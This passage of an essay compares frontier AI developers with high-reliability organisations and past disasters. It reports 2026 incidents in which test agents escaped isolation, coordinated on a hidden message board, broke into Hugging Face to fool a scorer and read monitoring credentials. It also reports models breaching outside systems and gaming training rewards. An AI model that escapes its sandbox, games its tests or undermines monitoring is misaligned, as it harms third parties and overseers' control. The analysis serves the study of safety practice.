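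High-reliability researchers also emphasise reporting small errors, which can reveal a weakness before it causes an accident. In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) centred their theory on this kind of constant attention, which they called "collective mindfulness". The carriers did not fully follow the principle. If somebody corrected a wrong setting in time, it did not count as a reportable incident, so nobody wrote it down.

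Good practices survived high turnover on the carriers, whereas in the Indian textile plants a change of manager often ended them. Senior enlisted specialists, who moved between similar ships and often had many years of experience, taught the newcomers, including the officers above them. The researchers came to think that turnover even helped, because new officers questioned old habits and constant teaching kept people from becoming complacent.

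Air traffic control relied more than aircraft carriers did on stable teams and long experience. Controllers kept aircraft miles apart, whereas carriers worked close to the limit of what was possible. This makes it harder to draw up a list for the threshold claim, because two of the most reliable organisations studied had opposite policies on staff turnover and safety margins.

### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

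The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. He identified two properties that make this likely. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means there is little slack or delay between parts, so one failure quickly leads to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a muddle in one department can last for months without harming the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a small fault grew into a crisis while operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor.

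Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Kroll and colleagues point out that they can happen when every part works as designed, as the infusion pump's parts did. Safeguards help less than one would hope, because each new one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require contradictory forms of organisation. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling leaves no time to work out what to do and so requires central control and drilled responses. He doubted that any organisation could provide both. The Berkeley studies are the best reply, since the carriers' crews seem to have managed both by switching between a strict hierarchy and a much looser arrangement several times a day.

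The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow. No accidental nuclear war had happened, everyone involved wanted to avoid one, the government spent heavily on preventing it, and the staff were disciplined and well trained. If high reliability was possible anywhere, it should have been possible there.

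The archives contained many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for a person. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, signalling that war had begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had detected a satellite just as somebody ran a test tape simulating an attack, and their superiors could be sure of the mistake only when nothing exploded. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of Sagan's cases, in which the Air Force went ahead with a planned missile test from a California base in the middle of the crisis.

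Sagan also found a safeguard that had created a new danger. In the 1960s, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons regularly flew near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. Its bombs did not cause a nuclear explosion, but if they had, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

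Sagan concluded that the record fits Perrow's theory better, and that luck and individuals' good sense prevented disaster at least as much as the system did. A defender of high reliability theory could answer that the officer on the runway was part of the system, and that something worked in every close call. American bombers also flew about 20 million miles on alert around the time of the crisis without a reported accident.

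The absence of an accidental war does little to settle the argument. If the risk was one in 1,000 each year, the chance of avoiding such a war through 45 years of the Cold War was about 96%. If the risk was one in 100, the chance was still 64%. So this record favours the lower estimate by only about three to two. Most of the evidence has to come from the close calls, which the two sides interpret differently. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the accident has not happened yet.

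### Few cases and long practice

The founders of high-reliability research admit that it has weaknesses. Roberts writes that researchers still have no agreed definition of a high-reliability organisation. Rochlin proposed six criteria in 1993, but they mostly describe the demands on an organisation, such as the need to avoid learning by trial and error because the first error could be catastrophic. An organisation could meet all six and still have a terrible accident. Roberts also notes that most studies choose organisations because they are already reliable, or ought to be. Without comparing them with similar organisations that failed, researchers can't tell which practices mattered.

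The team also studied only parts of larger organisations, and the rest were not always so reliable. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owned Diablo Canyon, also owned a gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. The Federal Aviation Administration ran the admired air traffic control system, but it also certified the 737 MAX. Even the Enterprise ran aground off San Diego, possibly in part because of an unusually demanding exercise. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a later study of air traffic control, reports a gap between the theory and what people do.

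This helps to reconcile the Berkeley team's findings with Jackall's. He studied upper-middle managers, whereas the team mostly watched people handling aircraft. Officers told the researchers that politics played little part in promotion below the rank of captain but more above it. Naval officers also change jobs quickly, as Jackall's managers did, but they can hardly leave a job before their mistakes are noticed when a dozen people hear them within seconds. The speed and visibility of feedback may explain more of the contrast than any difference in character between sailors and executives. If so, an organisation working on a problem with slow or ambiguous results will probably resemble Jackall's companies more closely, unless it deliberately guards against this.

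Reliable habits also took a long time to build and could disappear quickly. Roberts says that all three organisations needed many years to reach the standard her team observed. Federal regulation of American aviation began in 1926, but in the mid-1930s controllers still tracked aircraft by moving weights across a map and had no direct radio link to the pilots. When the Soviet Union was fitting out a large nuclear carrier in the 1980s, Rochlin and his co-authors predicted that its crew would need several training periods of two or three years each to approach Western standards, and would probably lose lives in the process. On an American carrier, cutting the training period by two weeks visibly raised the risks. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safe anaesthesia, describes how the submarine Greeneville lost its culture of reliability within hours. The submarine hit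 a Japanese fishing vessel after crew members failed to question their captain, although questioning him was part of their job.

None of the three organisations built its reliability around a new and poorly understood technology. The carriers came closest, when they adopted jets and angled decks after 1946. No manuals explained how to combine these with existing routines, and crews could practise only at sea, so they learned on the job, and many airmen died. Rochlin and his co-authors call the Navy's written procedures a "book of historical errors", which an organisation that must avoid even a first error would not have to start from.

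The best counterexample may be the US Navy's nuclear reactors. *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, by a practitioner with experience of naval nuclear work, notes that the Berkeley team's original studies did not cover the carriers' propulsion plants. The Navy put its first reactor to sea in 1955, when the technology was about a dozen years old, and says that it has never had a reactor accident. The US Army was developing small reactors at about the same time, and one exploded in Idaho in 1961, killing three men. So good organisation may have made a large difference even with a new technology. But the Navy's engineers had first run a full-size prototype on land, and physicists already understood the chain reaction that the engineers had to control.

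## What is known about AI developers

Nobody seems to have published comparable fieldwork on a frontier developer. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies disclose, what people who have resigned say, and what a few investigators learn when the companies let them in for short visits. Much of this evidence dates from the summer of 2026, after AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called these the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models attacking real people and companies on their own.

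Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of its safety goals will need people across many departments to work together.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Before developers release a model, they test how well it can attack computer systems, so that they know what safeguards it needs. In July 2026 OpenAI was running one such test, ExploitGym, on two models. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do, and it relied on keeping the models' agents cut off from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages on an internal system, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

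METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack, mainly to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. In the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, the company gives these dates:

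- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
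- On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.
- On 19 July, another alert led staff to start stopping the tests, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they realised that OpenAI's agents were probably the intruders at Hugging Face, and on 21 July the company said so publicly.

In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although one of their own teams had seen it nearly six weeks before and the staff on call about a week before. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests anybody hid it. This is very close to what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA, and also resembles a hidden-profile task. Security staff could see odd network traffic, but researchers who study how models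 misbehave were better placed to see why agents talking to each other was a bad sign. OpenAI now says recognising such behaviour can take several specialist teams.

Three warnings came before the attack. If each had an independent 70% chance of making somebody halt the tests until they understood the cause, all three would fail less than 3% of the time. The chances may have been lower, but OpenAI's planned remedies suggest that the three responses shared a weakness. The company is now working out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or shut down a system. Staff who judged the alert of 27 June probably had much less guidance.

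These warnings may look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other alerts that summer concerned something harmless. The response of 5 July is easier to criticise, because by then staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system. Yet they resumed testing within two days, much as Starliner's investigators had often applied a fix without finding the cause.

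The delay on 19 July also did damage, because agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems between the alert and when staff began to stop the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to weaken the monitoring as well as get past the barriers, which could lead to a common-cause failure, where one event defeats several safeguards.

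OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff are supposed to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to go ahead. It is not yet known whether staff will follow the rule after a dozen false alarms have interrupted an expensive training run. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it is easier to build a monitor that catches an incident one already understands than one that catches the next incident.

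### How much of this outsiders could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and had to rely on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

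OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, which looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. METR's work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source on the missed warnings of May and June and on who knew what. Those admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but it is much harder to judge what the company may have left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report was more technical.

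OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that nothing important is missing except where the report notes it. It took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Unlike the Rogers Commission, investigators who depend on invitations will always face this problem, however honest they are.

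### A misunderstanding with a contractor

Anthropic searched its own records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and within two days found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests.

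Neither company knew that the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledges that either could have found out by checking it beforehand or by reading the logs more carefully. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations that the models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its first search and came across the relevant records in August, while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

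| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| First three Anthropic incidents | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | August at the earliest | September |

In the cases with known dates, both companies told the victims and the public within about a week of understanding what had happened. Recognising the incidents took much longer. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended, and it was helped by a victim who had noticed the attack and said so publicly. Anthropic took about three months for its earliest case in the first group and at least six months for the fourth incident. Like the Indian textile plants, Anthropic kept records but made too little use of them.

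In a letter to Anthropic, Congressman Casar (2026) writes that nothing in the company's reply to him suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had not answered his questions about whether anybody had seen unusual traffic before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He also asked whether the company could now affirm that there had been only three incidents, and a week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth.

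Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a company's first account of its own incident is provisional, and the error in this one made the models look better than they were.

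On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company during a test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported the story from unnamed sources the same day, so it is hard to know when or whether Meta would otherwise have announced it. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The News. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

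One contractor's tests were involved in the incidents at both Anthropic and Meta. If each company used its own tester, and each tester independently had a 10% chance of leaving a connection open, both companies would have the problem 1% of the time. If they shared a tester who set up both tests in the same way, the figure would be close to 10%. Outside testers are meant to make safety checks more independent, but when several developers hire the same one, one mistake can affect all of them.

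### Checks that fell behind

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) is probably the most detailed account of ordinary work inside a frontier developer. Part of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. If a flaw in a task lets the model earn the reward by cheating, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere too.

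By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production models' training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired task to pass again. Even then, some human reviewers dismissed accurate warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

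Human reviewers can cancel the monitor's warnings but cannot add their own, so the two checks together remove fewer flawed tasks than the monitor would alone. If the monitor flags 80% of flawed tasks and reviewers uphold 80% of those flags, staff remove only 64% of the flawed tasks. Reviewers are still useful because they also dismiss false alarms. Sah and Stiglitz's models would suggest making flags harder to dismiss when a flawed task does much more harm than a delay, and Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria.

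Also in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met strict criteria for returning to their previous work. This effort happened before anyone at the company knew about the break-ins. Like the shuttle's reviewers, Anthropic's staff worked hard on the risks they had identified, but Anthropic writes that it overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where its models were already attacking real organisations.

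Another, longer lapse involved the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anybody make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed this in an August risk report, in which it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

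Because so much of the evidence is self-reported, the number of known incidents is a poor way to compare companies. A developer that has four incidents and finds them all will report twice as many as one that has 20 and finds one in ten. Anthropic looks bad here partly because it searched hard and published the results. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst ones.

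Outside ratings have a related limit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, largely using documents the companies publish and answers they give. These sources can show whether a company has a procedure for serious alerts, but not how the person on call will respond to one, which was what mattered at OpenAI on 27 June.

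### People who resigned

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned and said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic. Many others have since left AI companies with similar complaints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone.

David Robinson's complaint is more specific, which makes it more useful for studying organisations. He left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. At OpenAI he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length. Robinson thinks AI companies need to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of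 backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running a reactor.

One employee cannot know everybody's background at a large company, but OpenAI could easily check its personnel records and refute him. Instead, Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He added that practices good enough for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Achiam was speaking for himself, but agreement from a current employee is stronger evidence than another resignation.

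Achiam's reply also raises the question of whether OpenAI's safety work was always poor or has failed to keep up with its models. Robinson says the need for outside safety experts is new, because the systems of six months earlier were much less dangerous. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a company has to prepare for the models it is about to build. The organisations Robinson admires took many years to become reliable, so a developer that waits until it needs their standards will probably get them too late.

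Former and current OpenAI employees also disagree about iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regrets helping to popularise the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from use what they can't learn otherwise, but says the term became an excuse for releasing products with known flaws. A current employee who posts as "roon" replied that the practice had been a massive success. He argued that if companies now know it is too dangerous to go much further, they learned this from iterative deployment. Both could be right, because a company learns much less from releasing a model when it already knows about the flaws.

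All this testimony comes from people who chose to speak. Employees who resign in protest are likely to have seen the worst of a company or to have judged it most harshly, as Jackall's whistleblowers may have done. Those who stay may be biased in its favour, since they often own shares in it. The resignations are also not independent, since each makes the next easier, and Robinson admits that his has become a cliché. But he and Coxon did not just repeat each other, since his worries are mostly about ordinary safety and Coxon's are about human extinction. Mowshowitz also faults OpenAI for firing three safety researchers in the week that Robinson left, but the dismissals are hard to interpret without knowing the reasons for them.

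Mowshowitz, a severe critic of the whole industry, thinks Anthropic has a much better safety culture than OpenAI. But he has recently met people at Anthropic who believe they will muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. That confidence looks misplaced after the summer's incidents.

### Comparing AI companies with past disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents are already at work in AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They think AI developers are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing because they face all four at once and no developer is much more than a decade old, whereas Boeing had 50 years of experience with the 737.

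The incident reports allow a partial test of this argument. Structural secrecy fits best, since OpenAI's account says one team had a warning that the responsible leaders did not have. That account is stronger evidence than Barkett and colleagues offer, which is mainly complaints about priorities from researchers who left.

Production pressure is also visible at Anthropic, which added new training tasks faster than it checked them. Barkett and colleagues make the more specific claim that people who argue for caution at AI companies now have to prove their case, as at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before any of these companies sold access to a large language model. Those three works predict that competition will have such effects, but they are too early to show that it has. The decision on 27 June to let a test continue is consistent with the claim,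 but it is only one decision.

A record of success provides very little assurance if the people keeping it would not have recognised a failure. At Anthropic, some of the test runs that seemed to have gone well were break-ins that nobody had noticed. Before Challenger, NASA also relied too heavily on its past flights, but those flights really had been safe.

The Federal Aviation Administration gradually became less independent of Boeing. AI developers have never had a regulator of that kind, so "erosion" is the wrong word for the state of their oversight. Barkett and colleagues themselves call governance of the field embryonic, and METR's visit to OpenAI and the letters from Congress are more like the first steps of outside oversight. The practical danger is similar, though, because the developers still write most of the rules and carry out most of the checks.

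It is less clear whether all this amounts to normalisation of deviance. At NASA, reviewers accepted more and more damage over several years. At OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face came less than three months after agents first improperly wrote a file to the internal system, and the leaders who might have come to accept the message board didn't know about it. The incident looks more like a failure to recognise something new. It could have been the beginning of normalisation if the agents had done nothing worse and the staff on call had seen a few more such alerts.

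Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof", since companies that are learning under difficult conditions would also revise their policies and lose staff. They suggest looking at how the companies' published safety rules change. A learning company's revisions should follow new information about safety, while a drifting company's should follow moves by competitors and make the rules more permissive.

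In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Barkett and colleagues would expect a drifting company to adopt this kind of rule, which depends on what competitors are doing. There is also a good-faith argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one.

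One revision is not enough to tell whether a company is drifting or learning. Suppose a drifting company loosens its rules soon after a rival's move 70% of the time, and a learning company does so 30% of the time, by coincidence. One such revision then favours drift by 7 to 3. If seven out of ten revisions fit the pattern and they are independent, together they favour drift by about 30 to 1. The real test will be harder, because AI companies release models so often that almost any revision follows soon after a rival's launch.

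### Pauses and delays

The best evidence against Barkett and colleagues is that developers have sometimes stopped. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and of the models derived from it. In August it paused some other training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It reportedly also shelved the October release of an updated version, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and paused the riskier part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

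These pauses put the companies at some disadvantage, because their rivals did not all stop at the same time. Unlike Mulloy, who waived his own launch constraint on the shuttle, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work, and some of Anthropic's riskier training tasks were still on hold at the end of August. Managers who cared only about speed probably would not have paused voluntarily.

However, the pause was not entirely voluntary. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, other states had told it to preserve documents, and members of Congress were questioning Anthropic. A company that pauses while officials and reporters are watching may be acting on its safety rules or protecting its reputation, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. A pause of weeks is also short compared with the months it takes to develop a model, or the 32 months NASA waited after Challenger before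 flying the shuttle again.

Restraint is more informative when it comes before any public embarrassment. Anthropic's best examples are from February and April. In February it threw away three days of training, a small sacrifice, after a model had shown signs of gaming its rewards. In April it made a larger sacrifice when it stopped changing its training tasks for a month. The April freeze is the clearest sign so far that a frontier developer can notice that its checks are failing and slow down to repair them without a scandal forcing it to. But Anthropic published the details only after the July incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful.

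METR, an outside organisation, may soon be able to check some of this. Anthropic has agreed to give it at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, compared with the six days it had at OpenAI, and will let employees share confidential information. If METR's investigators can question the people who dismissed a warning or assumed that Irregular had closed a connection, they could learn things about how a frontier developer works that have not been published.

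## Whether AI alignment needs an exceptional organisation

Most of the AI companies' lapses in 2026 were of familiar kinds, and organisations with similar defects have solved hard problems before. People who expect alignment to be different usually argue something like this:

1. At some point a developer will run an AI system that could do irreversible harm to the whole world if it were misaligned.
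2. Nobody can safely test that system beforehand in the conditions that matter most, so the developer cannot learn from its failure.
3. The developer therefore has to judge in advance whether its alignment methods will work, and hold back if they will not.
4. Ordinary organisations are bad at judging ideas in a field they do not understand, and at stopping work they have invested in.
5. So only an exceptional organisation will avoid catastrophe.

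The conclusion, that solving alignment takes an organisation above some threshold of competence, is slightly too strong even if the premises are true, because an organisation that judges ideas badly may still pick the right one by luck. Jackall's account of corporate managers and NASA's years of accepting damaged O-rings give some support to the low opinion of ordinary organisations. Most of the disagreement is about whether alignment allows retries, separate checks on each part and a clear way to tell whether it has succeeded.

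### Yudkowsky's six standards

Yudkowsky drew up his list in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like, and MIRI published it in May 2022. The list has six dimensions, each with several levels. For example, a project reaches the lowest level of security if strangers cannot wander through the building. The table gives the level he considers adequate.

| Dimension | What counts as adequate |
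|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the AI if the board suddenly tries to release it to the public. |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees that some findings must stay secret, and people learn only what they need for their work. |
| Operational security | Major governments could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. Staff pass government-style screening, and the code runs on guarded computers with no outside connection. |
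| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff are explicitly committed to a long-run future based on what humanity would want on careful reflection. In the short run, they put avoiding harm ahead of doing everything that seems like a good idea. |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead has proved able to invent deep new safety measures, and nobody can overrule that person for political reasons. The project writes down the assumptions its safety depends on and keeps checking them. |
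| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else. |

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, commented under Yudkowsky's essay in 2022 that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six.

The list includes secrecy, security and a long lead because of rivals. Yudkowsky expected that, for at least a year, a developer would have an AI it could not yet use safely but that a thief could make world-destroying by removing its safeguards. Someone who doubts that scenario has much less reason to demand a two-year lead. The list barely covers how warnings reach the people in charge, which was OpenAI's main difficulty before the attack on Hugging Face.

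Yudkowsky adds that when two projects merge, the result inherits the weaker standard. If a company that screens its staff merges with one that only has them sign confidentiality agreements, the merged company will have unscreened staff. This is the logic of the weakest-link game, and it is convincing for secrecy and security. He says something similar applies to the other dimensions, but it can hardly apply to resources, since a merger pools computing power and removes a competitor. A merger could also improve a project's alignment mindset if the better technical lead ended up in charge.

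He calls the difficulty of acquiring an alignment mindset "the real killer", because nobody can give clear instructions for it. People who lack it also cannot easily recognise it in others, much as Wentworth's medieval lord could not judge between his two advisers. In 2017 he thought that a new project would in practice have to trust him or Nate Soares, though he did not rule out one led by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He may have been right that such people are scarce, but it is very hard for anybody else to test a standard that depends on the approval of two or three named people.

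Even a project that met all six standards would probably fail, in his view, because the technical problem is so hard. He pictures the chance of success as a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. If $x$ measures how well placed a project is, then

$$P(S) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

In an invented example, raising $x$ from −7 to −5 increases the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.7%, whereas raising it from −1 to 1 increases the chance from 27% to 73%. Yudkowsky guessed that if DeepMind closed off its research, secured it, and somehow gained the right mindset and command, it would only start to leave the flat bottom of the curve. Like Kremer's chain of tasks, the curve is formally a version of the weak claim, but near the bottom it comes close to the strict claim. More hopeful people mostly think developers are already some way up the curve.

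Bensinger's comments also support this view. He quotes a 2017 MIRI strategy document that lists two conditions for success: an adequate project with a technological lead, and a detailed understanding of how the AI's parts work together. When he listed what MIRI most needed in 2022, he put people with promising new alignment ideas far ahead of competent executives.

### A plan that depends on being able to stop

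A leading proposal for aligning very capable AI is to use each system to help align a slightly stronger one. Raymond Arnold argues in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023) that this plan has a premise its supporters rarely state: before every step, somebody has to ask whether the next system is safe to run, and the company has to be able to stop for as long as it takes if the answer is no.

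Arnold has managed people, and his reasons for doubting that companies can do this are mostly practical. When a project stops, its staff wait for instructions or worry about their jobs, and managers have to deal with them just when they most need to think about the dangerous system. Researchers who disagree with the decision can take what they know to a less careful company. Warning signs are often subtle, and people are especially likely to overlook one that would force them to abandon a major plan. Many engineers have also encountered pointless safety procedures and may try to get around the useful ones.

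The number of steps makes this worse. Suppose that one new system in ten is dangerous, and that the developer recognises and stops 80% of the dangerous ones. Its chance of getting through ten generations without running a dangerous system is $(1 - 0.1 \times 0.2)^{10}$, or about 82%. If it stops 95% of them, the chance rises to about 95%. On these assumptions, a better organisation greatly reduces the risk, but an ordinary one still has a good chance of avoiding a dangerous system.

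Arnold's best comparison is with a group of five hospitals in Iowa that set out to copy high-reliability organisations. The group says it greatly reduced serious accidents, but this took about eight years, and Arnold is not sure he believes the figures. Hospitals also find out quickly when they have harmed a patient. An AI company may not have eight years to change its culture.

Arnold admits he may not be able to argue persuasively that organisational adequacy must be a top-three priority. He bases his view on a decade of trying to change cultures, which he found hard. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that developers can stop some work for weeks. Arnold's plan may require them to stop their main project indefinitely, perhaps while competitors carry on. No developer has yet had to do that.

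### Whether it has to work the first time

Being able to stop matters most if a mistake would be final. One argument that it would be starts from engineers who build things like space probes, which also have to work first time. These engineers know exactly what each part should do in every situation it will meet. They understand the physics well enough to predict how each part will behave, and they check their predictions with many safe tests.

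It is hard to see how developers could do the same for an AI that founded and ran a company on its own for years. Much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify its behaviour in advance. Developers also could not safely rehearse the situation that matters most, in which many copies of a very capable system have a real opportunity to take control. The infusion pump passed a one-hour test in a cold chamber but failed in a real winter, and the difference between test and real conditions would be far greater for the AI.

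One reasonable objection is that developers already write long documents about how their models should behave, on subjects from medical advice to weapons, and that these have grown along with the models' abilities. Another is that engineers could make a model extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as refusing a certain kind of request, without solving every problem that a society full of AI would bring. Such documents and narrow reliability would both help, but a written rule does not ensure that a model will follow it in an unfamiliar situation, and a success rate of 99.99% in familiar conditions may be a poor predictor of how the model will behave in unfamiliar ones.

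The most important objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can test each model in conditions only slightly different from those of the previous one. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, this has persuaded some researchers that alignment does not have to work first time. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it. He expects no single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because models are so expensive to build and progress has been so smooth. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve.

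Another reason for optimism is that today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they gain a good understanding of human values before developers start to correct their behaviour. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

However, Leike also told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agree that the crucial test will be overseeing systems more capable than people. Developers could learn from the incidents of 2026, as the optimists would expect. But some of the failures went unrecognised for weeks or months, and gradual progress helps only if developers recognise a failure before they build the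 next model.

Developers may also have a fair chance of aligning AI even if they are badly run. Nobody knows how hard it is to align AI of roughly human ability, and it may be easy. Aligned systems might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and could help with research, repair weaknesses in computer security, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough for governments to act. Simple precautions, such as training some AI systems to find faults in others, might work well even if companies apply them clumsily. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both looked far more chaotic from the inside than they do in popular histories.

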